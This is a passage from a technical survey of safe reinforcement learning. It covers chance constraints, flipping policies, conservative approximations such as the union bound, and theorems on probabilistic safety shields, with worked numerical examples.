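The enlarged model can be very large because different histories can leave exponentially many different budgets, which is one reason the problem remains NP-hard. An agent that starts without knowing the transitions cannot avoid all violations. Xiong and colleagues' learner initially treats every action as safe and removes actions as it discovers where they lead. Over T steps in a model with S states, its total violation grows roughly as √(ST), and they prove that no learner can improve on this dependence on S and T in general.

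### Chance constraints and one bit of memory

If the limit allows violations on a fraction δ of runs, the argument for deterministic policies fails. A feasible policy may choose at random between two policies, one that violates the limit more often than δ allows and one that violates it less often. The riskier policy may supply most of the reward, but it is infeasible on its own.

Control engineers often use a joint chance constraint, which requires the agent to avoid unsafe states throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a chance constraint in which C counts the unsafe steps and B is 0. The probability depends on the whole run, so the agent may need more than the current state to choose its action. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* solves this by adding one bit to the state. The bit starts at 1 and switches permanently to 0 when the agent first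 enters an unsafe state. Its expected final value is the probability of a safe run.

The chance constraint is therefore an expected-cost limit on the enlarged model, and the results for a single such limit apply. Some optimal policy chooses at random between two deterministic policies, each depending on the state, the time and the bit. In a finite model, the agent can instead randomise between two actions in only one situation.

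To find the two deterministic policies, the algorithm pays the agent a bonus λ for finishing a run safely and solves the resulting unconstrained problem. A larger bonus never makes the best policy less safe. The algorithm repeatedly halves an interval of possible bonuses until it has one policy that is slightly too risky and another that is safe enough. If their probabilities of a safe run are V₁ and V₂, it picks the safer policy with probability

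(1 − δ − V₁) / (V₂ − V₁),

which meets the limit exactly. The guaranteed bound on the error halves with each step.

Both the bit and the draw can increase reward. Suppose an agent must cross two stretches of ground. On each, the long way is safe and earns 1, while the short way earns 3 but has a 10% chance of an accident. An accident counts as an unsafe state but does not stop the agent. At most 15% of runs may include an accident.

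| What the policy may use | Best reward |
|---|---|
| No randomness and no memory | 4 |
| The bit, but no randomness | 4.2 |
| A separate coin toss on each stretch, but no memory | 5.12 |
| One draw at the start, but no bit | 5.16 |
| One draw at the start and the bit | 5.2 |

A deterministic agent cannot plan to take the short way twice, because 19% of its runs would then include an accident, which is above the 15% limit. With the bit, it can take the short way first and then take it again only if it has already had an accident, since that run already counts as unsafe. This policy earns 4.2 and has an accident on 10% of runs. The optimal mixture follows this policy with probability 4/9 and otherwise takes the short way twice. Its reward is 4/9 × 4.2 + 5/9 × 6 = 5.2, and its accident rate is exactly 15%. Even with the bit, the best deterministic policy therefore earns 1 less than the optimal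 mixture.

Both policies in the mixture begin with the short way, so the agent can postpone its random choice. If it crosses the first stretch safely, it takes the short way on the second with probability 5/9. It does not randomise anywhere else.

Taking more risks after an accident is optimal here but may be undesirable in practice, and *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* calls this "controversial". In its simulated fishery, the stock must stay above a critical level with probability 75%. The optimal policy catches 130.13 units of fish, compared with 121.69 for a policy from an older method that penalises every unsafe step. Part of the gain comes from fishing whatever remains when a collapse is likely. The formulation suits tasks that restart after each run and in which a second violation does no further harm.

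One bit is not enough when the chance constraint limits a total cost, because the agent must track how much budget is left. Lu and Yi show that the state, the time and the rounded remaining budget are enough to compute the probability that a deterministic policy overspends its rounded budget, working backward from the last step.

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, extend the method to infinite runs. They add a variable that equals 1 only at the step of the first violation, so its expected sum over all steps is the probability of ever violating the constraint. A second variable tracks the discount γᵗ, because the objective is discounted and the constraint is not. They report that their algorithm converges to a deterministic policy on the enlarged state that is feasible and optimal.

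Such a result needs conditions that exclude problems like the two crossings. Letting the agent there rest in a safe state forever after the second stretch makes the run endless, but a deterministic agent still cannot match the mixture. One sufficient condition is that the curve of best trade-offs between performance and safety has no straight segments. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* notes that the optimal mixture then reduces to a single deterministic policy. Observable noise can also close the gap between deterministic and stochastic policies, as in the atomless models.

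### Flipping policies

A limit on the whole run lets an agent that has been lucky so far take more risks later. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (*Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, NeurIPS 2024) instead use a constraint that restarts at every step. Whenever the agent is in a safe state, the next T states must all be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. They look for the best stationary policy and allow continuous states and actions.

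Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following an optimal policy afterwards. Let P\*(s, a) be the probability that the next T states are then safe. The Bellman equation of Shen and colleagues expresses the best value of each state as a choice of a probability distribution μ over actions:

V\*(s) = max over μ of E[Q\*(s, a)], subject to E[P\*(s, a)] ≥ 1 − δ,

where both expectations are over actions a drawn from μ.

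Their optimality theorem reduces this choice to two actions and the probability of picking the first. The proof applies the earlier convexity argument to single actions instead of whole policies. Each action is a point in the plane with coordinates P\* and Q\*, and the best permitted average of these points needs at most two of them. A flipping policy is therefore optimal among stationary policies. The theorem assumes that:

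- the set of actions is compact and the reward is continuous;
- the next state is a continuous function of the state, the action and a random disturbance;
- a continuous function g defines the safe states as those with g ≤ 0, and the largest value of g over the next T steps is exactly 0 with probability zero.

Under the same assumptions, they prove that a deterministic policy is optimal when δ = 0, as with almost-sure limits. When δ > 0, the agent may have to randomise in many states, because each safe state has its own limit.

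The equation is easiest to justify for T = 1, when the probability that the next state is safe depends only on the current state and action. For longer windows, the probability of staying safe also depends on later choices, so the limit in one state can restrict what the agent does in another. For example, let T = 2 and δ = 0.1. From state s, the agent has a 10% chance of entering an unsafe state whatever it does, and otherwise reaches state x. At x, it can wait, which is safe and earns nothing, or take an action that earns 1 and has a 5% chance of leading to an unsafe state. Nothing happens after that.

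The first step from s uses up the whole allowance, so a feasible stationary policy must wait at x and earns nothing there. Viewed from x alone, however, the rewarding action is safe with probability 95%, and the equation gives x a value of 1. Under Shen and colleagues' definitions, the equation therefore seems to need a further condition when T is above 1. The two-action argument still works when the choice does not affect other states' limits.

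They also consider mixtures that choose at random, once at the start, between two deterministic policies from a parametrised family, such as neural networks of a fixed shape. Let J(δ) be the best reward of a single policy in the family when the average probability of violation may be at most δ. If J is strictly convex on an interval, a mixture earns strictly more reward than the best single policy at every δ inside the interval, because a straight line between two points on a strictly convex curve lies above the curve. A mixture can also earn more when J is not strictly convex. In the two-crossings problem, J rises in steps and the mixture gains 1.

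### Limits that apply after every history

In the example with states s and x, if the agent sometimes reached x by a safe route, a policy with memory could do better by waiting only after arriving from s and taking the rewarding action otherwise. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, show that policies without memory can lose reward in this way even when they may randomise freely. Their constraint requires that, after every history the policy can produce, the expected discounted cost from then on stays within a threshold θ(s) for the current state s.

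In their example, the agent starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and moves to s₃ in either case. There it chooses between action a, which has no reward or cost, and action b, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The run then ends. The thresholds are θ(s₁) = 0 and θ(s₂) = θ(s₃) = 1.

A stationary policy takes b at s₃ with some fixed probability p. Its expected discounted cost from s₁ is γp, which must not exceed 0, so p must be 0 and the policy earns nothing. A policy that remembers its starting state can take a after s₁ and b after s₂. This policy meets every threshold and earns γ/2, the most that any feasible policy can earn. Letting the policy depend on time instead does not help, because the agent always reaches s₃ at the same step.

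An ordinary expected-cost limit would not require memory here. With a budget of γ/2 for the whole process, a stationary policy could take b half the time and earn the same γ/2. Under the subprocess constraint, the agent cannot balance runs that start in s₁ against runs that start in s₂.

Raising the threshold at s₁ to a value t between 0 and γ makes randomising useful as well. A stationary stochastic policy can then earn t, and a deterministic policy with memory still earns γ/2 as long as t is below γ. A stochastic policy with memory can take b with probability t/γ after s₁ and always after s₂, which earns (t + γ)/2. For γ = 0.9, the best rewards are:

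| Class of policies | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary deterministic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stationary stochastic | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Deterministic with memory | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Stochastic with memory | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Memory is worth more than randomness when t is below 0.45, and less when t is above it.

Restricting the search to stationary policies does not make it easier either. Gan and Mandal prove that even approximating the best stationary policy is NP-hard, but they give a polynomial-time algorithm for policies with memory. For each state, the algorithm approximates the set of reward–cost pairs that a feasible policy can achieve from that state on. While acting, the agent remembers one such pair as its target instead of the whole history. At each step, it uses the target to choose probabilities for its next action and a new target for each possible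 next state. The resulting policy earns within ε of the optimum and exceeds each threshold by at most δ, where δ is now a tolerance on cost.

Anytime limits require the agent to remember how much cost it has accumulated, whereas subprocess limits make past cost irrelevant in itself but require the agent to remember what it has committed to do from now on.

### Replacing a constraint with a stricter one

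When a constraint is hard to handle directly, many methods replace it with a conservative approximation, a stricter constraint that is easier to handle. The policies that satisfy the stricter constraint form a safe policy class, and any reward lost by the substitution counts as that class's loss.

Wachi and colleagues relate seven common constraints to one another and distinguish conservative approximations from transformations, which keep the feasible set unchanged. For example, a limit on expected time in unsafe states is a special case of an expected-cost limit, with a cost of 1 per unsafe step. An almost-sure limit on total cost can be rewritten as a limit on the cost of each step, with the remaining budget as the threshold. The remaining budget varies from run to run, so the two problems are equivalent only if the policy can track it.

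Capping the expected number of unsafe steps in a run, as described earlier, also caps the probability of a violation. If N is the number of unsafe steps, the indicator of "N is at least 1" never exceeds N, so taking expectations gives

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

This is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. The limit E[N] ≤ δ is therefore stricter than the joint chance constraint, but it is easier to use because E[N] is an ordinary expected cost and needs no additional bit in the state.

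The stricter limit, E[N] ≤ δ, excludes more policies when violations last longer. If runs with a violation have k unsafe steps on average, then E[N] = k P(N ≥ 1), so this limit allows a violation probability of at most δ/k.

In the two-crossings problem, a run rarely has two accidents, so k is close to 1. An agent without memory takes the short way with probability p on the first stretch and q on the second. The original constraint requires 0.1(p + q) − 0.01pq ≤ 0.15, while the union bound requires p + q ≤ 1.5. The stricter limit reduces the feasible area in the square of possible values of p and q from 0.903 to 0.875, or by about 3%. The best reward over all policies, including those with the bit, falls from 5.2 to 5. This is still more than the 4.2 that the best deterministic agent earns under the original limit.

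Now suppose that a single decision at the start makes all ten states of a run either unsafe, which earns 1, or safe, which earns nothing. With δ = 0.1, the chance constraint allows the unsafe option with probability up to 0.1, but the union bound allows it only up to 0.01. Each policy is defined by its probability of choosing the unsafe option, so the union bound excludes 90% of the feasible set and reduces the best expected reward by 90%.

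Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss in general. Their runs have T + 1 states, and they write the stricter limit in terms of the average fraction of time in unsafe states, which must not exceed δ/(T + 1). This is the same as E[N] ≤ δ. If the limit on this fraction were δ instead, every policy that satisfies the chance constraint would meet it, because the unsafe fraction of a run is at most 1 and is zero in a safe run. The best reward under the chance constraint, P\*, therefore lies between the best rewards under these two limits. With P̂ for the best reward under the stricter limit, they obtain

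P̂ ≤ P\* ≤ P̂ + λ̂ δ T/(T + 1).

Here λ̂ is the Lagrange multiplier of the stricter problem, roughly the reward gained for each unit its limit is relaxed. The result assumes that the parametrisation can represent every policy.

In the ten-state example, λ̂ is 1 and the bound on the loss is 0.09, which equals the loss. The bound can also be far larger than the loss. The two-crossings problem has three states per run, including the starting state, so T is 2 and λ̂ is 60. The bound is then 6, while the loss is 0.2. When δ is 0, both constraints require N to be zero with probability one, so they are equivalent, as Chen, Subramanian and Paternain point out.

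*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* compares a union-bound method with an exact method on a simulated vehicle that must trade control cost against safety, because the lowest-cost states are unsafe. With a required safety probability of only 0.1, the union-bound method finds a policy with a cost of 4113, compared with 1522 for the exact method. Choosing policies by the union-bound method but computing their safety exactly gives a cost of 3330, so most of the gap comes from choosing worse policies rather than from underestimating their safety. At a required probability of 0.6, the cost is 5822 for the union-bound method and 4122 for the exact method.

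The union bound can even exclude the safer of two policies. Suppose one policy has a 10% chance of three consecutive unsafe steps, and another has a 20% chance of a single unsafe step. With δ = 0.2, both satisfy the chance constraint. Their expected numbers of unsafe steps are 0.3 and 0.2, so the union bound admits only the second policy, which is twice as likely to violate safety.

Discounting can break the guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.9, an unsafe state at step 10 counts as only 0.35, so a limit of 0.1 on discounted unsafe time would allow almost 29% of runs to be unsafe at that step. Shen and colleagues use such a discounted limit to make their problem solvable with existing algorithms, and they prove that the limit is conservative if the discount factor is large enough and the window T is short enough.

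For a limit on total cost, Markov's inequality gives another conservative approximation. With non-negative costs and a positive budget, P(C > B) ≤ E[C]/B, so requiring E[C] ≤ δB is enough to satisfy the chance constraint. This can be very strict, as in the earlier single decision with actions "risky", "idle" and "careful", a budget of 0.5 and δ = 0.1. The chance constraint only requires the agent to take "risky" at most 10% of the time, but the substitute limits its expected cost to 0.05. By area in the triangle of possible action probabilities, the substitute excludes about 97% of the feasible policies. If "careful" earns 0.7, the best reward falls from 0.73 to 0.07, far below the 0.7 from always choosing "careful". That policy is the best deterministic one under the original constraint and never exceeds the budget, but the substitute excludes it.

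## Theorems on shields: forced exclusion and preserved optima

A conservative approximation shrinks the feasible set before the agent starts, whereas a shield checks each choice during the run and replaces those that break a rule. A shield can make every policy safe without excluding any safe policy if the limit allows no risk, but if the limit allows some risk, any ordinary shield that makes every policy safe must also exclude some safe ones. This exclusion does not always reduce the achievable reward, and an agent can avoid any loss by declaring its plans to the shield.

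### Shields when no risk is allowed

The constraint here is a limit ν on the probability of ever reaching a bad state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* calls a policy safe if it meets this limit, so the safe policies are exactly the feasible ones. A shield is a function that takes the history so far and the agent's proposed distribution over actions, and returns the distribution the agent actually follows. The same function must serve every policy, and it has no access to what a policy would do on other runs.

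Let V_min(s) be the smallest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from state s. An action is safe in s if it leaves this minimum unchanged, meaning that the average of V_min over the next states equals V_min(s). The classical shield, which the paper credits to Alshiekh and colleagues (2018), deletes every unsafe action from the proposed distribution and rescales the rest. If no actions remain, it picks uniformly among the safe ones.

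With ν = 0, this rule is safe and fully permissive. From a state with V_min = 0, an action is safe exactly when every possible next state also has V_min = 0. As with Xiong and colleagues' backward search, a policy is safe exactly when it takes only safe actions in every situation it can reach. The shield therefore alters only unsafe policies, and its reward loss is zero for every reward function.

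When ν is above 0, the classical shield is still safe whenever a safe policy exists, but it keeps the risk at its minimum and leaves the rest of the allowance unused. In an example adapted from the paper, a task has three stages. In each of the first two, the agent is either cautious, which is safe, or bold, which carries a 10% chance of ending in the bad state. The last stage carries a 10% chance whatever the agent does. The total risk is 10% if the agent is cautious twice, 19% if it is bold once, and 27.1% if it is bold twice. A limit of 20% therefore allows the agent to be bold once, but the classical shield blocks the bold action in both stages.

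A δ-shield, a common relaxation, accepts a choice if δ times the smallest risk achievable after that choice is at most V_min(s). In the three-stage task with δ = 0.5, being bold raises the smallest achievable risk from 0.1 to 0.19, and half of 0.19 is below 0.1, so the shield accepts it. The shield accepts being bold again in the second stage, and the total risk of 27.1% exceeds the limit. The rule is too strict when V_min(s) = 0, because it then rejects every choice with any risk, for any positive δ.

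### Why no shield can do both when some risk is allowed

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that, for every threshold ν strictly between 0 and 1, some five-state MDP has no shield that makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged. In the example for ν = 0.5, the only action in the initial state leads to branch 1 or branch 2 with equal probability. In either branch, the agent can "stop", which leads to a good final state, or "go", which leads to the bad state. A policy that goes in just one branch has a risk of exactly 0.5 and is safe, while a policy that goes in both has a risk of 1.

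Suppose that some shield has both properties, and apply it to the unsafe policy that goes in both branches. There are two cases.

- The shield changes the choice in branch 1. Now consider the safe policy that goes in branch 1 and stops in branch 2. On a run that enters branch 1, it produces the same history and proposes the same choice as the unsafe policy. The shield must change this choice as well, so it alters a safe policy.
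- The shield leaves the choice in branch 1 alone. That branch already uses up the whole allowance of 0.5, so the shield must change the choice in branch 2 to keep the policy safe. But then it also changes the safe policy that stops in branch 1 and goes in branch 2.

Either way, the shield alters a safe policy. All the policies in this proof are deterministic, so the problem does not come from randomised choices. More memory would not help either, because the history of a run in branch 1 contains no information about what the agent would do in branch 2.

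For other thresholds ν, only the first step has to change. Let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. The first step can lead to each branch with probability x, directly to the bad state with probability ν − x, and otherwise to the good state. Going in one branch then gives a risk of ν, and going in both gives ν + x.

The general reason is a property the paper calls history mixing. If a shield allows two policies, it also allows any policy that behaves like the first on some histories and like the second on others. A shield that allows "go only in branch 1" and "go only in branch 2" must therefore allow "go in both". When ν = 0, mixing is safe because any history along which the mixed policy reaches a bad state could also occur under one of the original policies. With a positive threshold, two policies can each reach the maximum allowed risk of entering a bad state through different histories,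 and their mixture can have twice that risk.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield for a positive threshold needs an assumed value for the risk in branches that the current run did not enter. The optimistic shield uses the lowest possible value, and the pessimistic shield uses the highest.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of incurred risk. For each step so far, it takes the increase in the smallest achievable risk that the agent's choice caused, and multiplies it by the probability of reaching that step:

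incurred risk = Σ Pr(history up to step k) × [Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k)].

Here d_k is the distribution over actions that the agent chose at step k, and Q_min(s, d) is the smallest achievable risk after choosing d in state s. The shield accepts a choice if the total, including that choice, is at most ν − V_min(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Otherwise it allows only safe actions.

The pessimistic shield works from the largest achievable risk, V_max. Its incurred safety adds up how far the agent's choices have reduced that risk, with the same weights:

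incurred safety = Σ Pr(history up to step k) × [V_max(s_k) − Q_max(s_k, d_k)].

It always accepts safe actions, and accepts any other choice only if the total, including that choice, is at least V_max(s₀) − ν.

In the three-stage task, the optimistic shield correctly handles every policy that doesn't randomise in the first stage. If the agent is bold first, its incurred risk is 0.09, below the permitted 0.1. Being bold again would bring the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks it. But if the agent tosses a fair coin in the first stage and is always bold in the second, the coin creates two branches, each with about half the probability, with incurred risks of 0.0855 and 0.09. The shield accepts both, although the policy's true risk is 0.2305.

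The pessimistic shield always keeps the agent within the risk limit, but whether it allows a plan depends on the order of the agent's choices. It requires an incurred safety of 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 before the agent may act boldly. An agent that starts cautiously accumulates 0.081, so it may act boldly afterwards. An agent that tries to act boldly first has accumulated none, so the shield blocks it, although both plans have a risk of 19%.

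A saturated shield is a safe shield that cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. The two-branch problem has one for every p from 0 to 1. The shield for a given p lets the agent go with probability at most p in branch 1 and at most 1 − p in branch 2, so the total risk is at most p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5. The optimistic shield would let the agent go in both branches, and the pessimistic shield in neither.

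| Shield, for 0 < ν < 1 | Makes every policy safe | Leaves every safe policy unchanged | Weaker guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | no | yes | on each run, the choices match those of some safe policy |
| Pessimistic | yes | no | it changes a choice only if the choices so far fit some unsafe policy |
| Saturated | yes | no | no safe shield allows all the same policies and one more |

"No" means that the guarantee fails in some MDPs. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and threshold, using the axiom of choice when the MDP contains cycles. The proof does not give a general way to compute one. The optimistic shield accepts a choice exactly when at least one saturated shield does. Every saturated shield accepts all the choices that the pessimistic shield accepts, and the paper conjectures that the pessimistic shield accepts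 every choice that all saturated shields accept.

### When forced exclusion costs reward

The impossibility theorem covers which policies a shield allows, but not how much reward they earn. To test whether exclusion reduces reward, suppose going earns 10 in branch 1 and 1 in branch 2, while stopping earns nothing. If the agent goes with probability p₁ in branch 1 and p₂ in branch 2, its expected reward is (10p₁ + p₂)/2, and the limit requires p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1. The best safe policy always goes in branch 1 and never in branch 2, for an expected reward of 5.

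| Shield | Highest permitted probability of going in branches 1 and 2 | Best reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical or pessimistic | 0 and 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Saturated, p = 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Saturated, p = 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| Saturated, p = 1 | 1 and 0 | 5 | 0 |

All three saturated shields are equally safe and none can be extended, but their losses range from zero to 90% of the attainable reward. If going earns x in branch 1 and y in branch 2, with x ≥ y, the loss is (1 − p)(x − y)/2. When x = y, the loss is zero for every p, although each shield still excludes infinitely many safe policies. Forced exclusion therefore does not imply a loss.

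However, a designer who must fix the shield before learning the reward cannot rule out a loss. In the two-branch problem, any safe shield must limit the probability of going to at most 1/2 in at least one branch. If only that branch carries a reward, the agent can earn at most half of what the best safe policy earns. The worst-case loss grows with the number of branches. With n equally likely branches and a threshold of 1/n, the permitted probabilities of going add up to at most 1, so at least one branch gets at most 1/n. If only that branch carries a reward, the agent loses at least a fraction 1 − 1/n of what the best safe policy earns, which is 90% for ten branches.

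In the three-stage task, the reward lost under the pessimistic shield also depends on the reward function. Suppose being bold earns 3 in the first stage and 1 in the second. The best safe policy is always bold in the first stage and bold about 12% of the time in the second, which earns 3.11. The pessimistic shield limits the agent to being bold at most 12% of the time in the first stage, so the best reward is 1.36. If the two rewards are swapped, the best safe policy is bold about 12% of the time in the first stage and always bold afterwards. The pessimistic shield allows this policy, so no reward is lost.

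### Keeping one chosen policy

If the reward is known in advance, the loss is avoidable, because for each safe policy there is a safe shield compatible with it. Let π be the policy to keep. The shield accepts the agent's proposal if π could have produced the history so far and the proposal is π's next choice. After any other proposal that it has to change, and on every history that π could not have produced, the shield allows only safe actions.

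This shield leaves π unchanged and is also safe for every other policy. Under the shield, any other policy can only follow π for a while and then switch to safe actions for good. After the switch, its risk is V_min of the current state, which is no greater than the risk of continuing with π. Its total risk is therefore no greater than that of π, which is at most ν.

Applying the construction to an optimal safe policy gives a shield that loses no reward. But finding that policy means solving the constrained problem first, and the agent could then follow the solution without a shield. The zero loss is also guaranteed only for the reward function used to find the policy. In the two-branch problem, the shield built around "go only in branch 1" loses 4.5 in reward if the rewards of the two branches are later swapped.

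*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* describes a method for building a shield without knowing the optimum in advance. The method starts from the classical shield and works through a log of past histories and choices. For each entry, it builds a point shield, which allows only that choice and the earlier choices that led to it. It adds the point shield to the current shield if every policy the combined shield allows has a risk of at most ν. The resulting shield is always safe and agrees with some saturated shield on every entry in the log.

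The order of the log then determines the reward loss. If going in branch 1 comes first, the shield allows it and must then block going in branch 2, and vice versa. A log recorded by an agent that is poor at judging which choices earn reward can therefore use up the allowance on choices that earn little. The paper suggests filtering early entries to address this.

The shield can also learn while the agent acts, provided it changes only between runs. Updating it after every step would break the guarantee. In the two-branch problem, suppose each run starts from the classical shield. Whichever branch the run enters, adding "go" for that branch alone gives a safe shield, so the agent goes. Both of the resulting shields meet the limit, but the agent reaches the bad state on every run.

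### Declaring the risk in advance

Every safe shield in the two-branch problem must fix how risk is divided between the branches. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead lets the agent choose this division. The agent maximizes discounted reward while keeping the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state at or below p.

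They use state augmentation: each state s comes with a safety level q, a cap on the probability of reaching an unsafe state from then on. The first level is p. At each step the agent chooses a distribution v over actions and also a level α(s′) for every possible next state s′. The shield accepts the choice if it meets two conditions:

- the declared levels fit within the current one: Σ v(a) P(s′ | s, a) α(s′) ≤ q, summed over actions and next states;
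- every declared level is achievable: α(s′) ≥ β(s′), where β(s′) is an upper bound on the smallest possible risk from s′.

If the process moves to s′, the agent continues there with the level α(s′) that it declared.

The safety theorem covers every memoryless policy on the enlarged states, both during and after training. The proof shows by induction that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most the current level q. This holds for n = 0 in any safe state. The probability for n + 1 steps is the average of the n-step probabilities from the next states. If a next state is safe, its probability is at most its declared level by the induction hypothesis. If it is unsafe, the same bound holds because β = 1 there, which forces the agent to declare a level of 1. By the first condition, the declared levels average at most q, so the bound also holds for n + 1 steps. Letting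 n grow extends it to endless runs.

The second theorem is that if β is exactly the smallest possible risk, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all safe policies in the original problem. For any safe policy, we can declare, for each next state, the true probability that the policy reaches an unsafe state from there. These declarations pass both conditions, so the shield allows the policy's behaviour, with the same reward. The class therefore has zero reward loss for every reward function.

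Some deterministic policy on the enlarged states is optimal, but it may randomise between the original actions. Each action in the enlarged model is a corner of the set of permitted distributions over the original actions, and each corner mixes at most two of those actions. In the original problem, the optimal policy is therefore a flipping policy with memory of its safety level.

In the two-branch problem, the agent starts with level 0.5 and declares levels α₁ and α₂ with α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1. These levels play the same role as p and 1 − p in the saturated shields. With rewards of 10 and 1, the agent declares 1 and 0, goes only in branch 1 and earns the optimal 5. If the rewards are swapped, it declares 0 and 1 and again earns 5 under the same shield.

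This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the shield in the theorem receives only the history and the proposed action. On a run that enters branch 1, that shield cannot distinguish "go in both branches" from "go only in branch 1". In the augmented model, the two policies already differ at the first step. The safe policy can declare levels 1 and 0 for branches 1 and 2. The unsafe policy would need to declare 1 and 1, and their average of 1 exceeds the starting level of 0.5, so the shield rejects the declaration before the process enters either branch.

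The theorem guarantees that every safe behaviour passes the shield if the agent makes suitable declarations. With unsuitable ones, the shield can still change a safe policy. For example, an agent that plans to go only in branch 1 but declares 0.5 and 0.5 may go there only half the time, although its plan was safe. Finding suitable declarations requires exactly the information about the other branches that an ordinary shield lacks.

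Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that the safety dynamics are known, meaning the transition probabilities among the state features that affect safety. The agent can still learn the reward and the rest of the environment by trial and error. In their version of Pacman, for instance, the safety model tracks the positions of the player and the ghost but ignores the coins. They note that the enlarged set of states and actions may slow learning.

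Computing β exactly usually takes too much computation, so algorithms approach the smallest risk from above. An overestimate keeps the agent safe but restricts its choices. If β is 0.01 instead of 0 in branch 2 and exact elsewhere, the agent must reserve a level of 0.01 for that branch. It can then go with probability at most 0.99 in branch 1, and its reward falls from 5 to 4.955. As β approaches the true minimum, the best reward under the shield approaches the optimum, provided some policy has a risk strictly below p. If p instead equals the smallest possible risk from the starting state, any overestimate there makes the problem look infeasible.

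### ProSh and budgets for expected cost

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues apply a similar idea to limits on expected discounted cost in ProSh, which does not require a model of the environment. The state now carries a budget x for the expected cost from then on. The agent proposes a probability π(a) for each action and attaches a budget y(a) to it. Let Q(s, a) be the smallest expected cost achievable after taking action a in state s. The proposal must satisfy

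y(a) ≥ Q(s, a) for every action a, and Σ π(a) y(a) ≤ x.

If the proposal costs too much, the shield does not block any single action. It mixes the proposed distribution with a backup action, the one with the smallest Q(s, a), and gives the backup just enough weight λ to meet the budget. If T = Σ π(a) y(a) is the total that the agent asked for and Q_b is the cost of the backup, then

λ = (T − x) / (T − Q_b).

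Their motivating example is equivalent to the earlier choice between "risky" and "idle", with a budget of 0.5 and no discounting. The best policy mixes the two equally and earns 0.5. A shield that blocks actions rules out "risky" because its cost of 1 exceeds the budget. A method that tracks the cost of each run, as *Saute RL* does, also rules it out because any run that includes it ends over budget, so both methods earn 0.

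Under ProSh, the costly action needs a budget of 1 and the other needs none. If the agent proposes each with probability 0.5, it needs a total budget of 0.5, and the shield accepts the proposal. If the agent always proposes the costly action, T = 1 and λ = 0.5, so the shield changes the proposal to the optimal mixture. If it proposes the costly action with probability 0.8, λ = 0.375, and the final probability of that action is again 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. After the agent takes the costly action, its remaining budget is 1, which is more than it started with, because the starting budget limits only the average cost over runs.

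As with safety levels, poor declarations reduce reward. If the agent proposes both actions with equal probability but attaches a budget of 0.4 to the free one, it requests a total budget of 0.7. The shield then cuts the probability of the costly action from 0.5 to about 0.36.

ProSh learns the function Q from experience, so its guarantees depend on the accuracy of the estimate. Let Δ be the largest error in the estimate of Q and γ the discount factor for cost. In the 2026 conference version, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound the expected cost of every shielded policy by

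x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where x₀ is the starting budget and must be at least the estimated minimum cost from the starting state. The bound can be loose. With γ = 0.995, the value in their experiments, an error of only 0.01 allows an excess of 4.

The accompanying optimality theorem covers only deterministic environments. It guarantees that some shielded policy achieves at least as much reward as the best policy within the budget d, and that its cost is at most d + 4Δ/(1 − γ). When Δ is positive, the shielded policy may need to exceed the budget slightly to match the optimum, but this excess shrinks to zero as Δ does.

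### Why random environments are harder for ProSh

In a deterministic environment, the whole remaining budget can go to the one possible next state. In a stochastic environment, something has to divide the budget among the possible next states. The 2025 shield leaves this to the agent and uses the known transition probabilities to check that the declared levels average to no more than the current one. ProSh has no such probabilities to check against. It uses a fixed rule instead, which sets the next budget x′ by

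γx′ = y(a) − Q(s, a) + γQ(s′),

where Q(s′) is the smallest expected cost from s′. Every next state gets the minimum that it needs plus the same surplus.

This rule balances the budget on average without a model. If Q is exact, Q(s, a) equals the immediate cost plus γ times the average of Q(s′), so the immediate cost plus γ times the average next budget equals y(a), whatever the transition probabilities are. But the rule does not account for where a surplus would earn the most reward.

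In the two-branch problem, this reduces the reward. Suppose "go" has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.5 and there is no discounting. The smallest expected cost is 0 everywhere before the agent goes, so each branch gets a budget of 0.5 and the agent can go with probability at most 0.5 in either branch. With rewards of 10 and 1, it earns 2.75, as it does under the saturated shield with p = 0.5, instead of 5. This loss occurs even with a perfect Q. With ten equally likely branches, a budget of 0.1 and all the reward in one branch, the agent can go in that branch only 10% of the time and loses 90% of the attainable reward.

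If both branches earn the same reward, the equal surplus does not reduce reward, so a stochastic environment does not always cause a loss. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave the general case open, but suggest learning a "risk-worthiness" function that would direct more of the budget to the states where it is most useful.

### Temporal-logic constraints

*SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) extends the method of declared risks to constraints written in CPCTL, a fragment of probabilistic temporal logic. A basic CPCTL constraint has the form "with probability at least q, condition A holds for ever, or until a moment when A and B both hold". The conditions can themselves contain such probabilities. For example, a designer can require that, with probability at least 0.9, a robot always stays in situations from which it has at least a 99% chance of never colliding. Requirements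 can be joined with "and" but not with "or".

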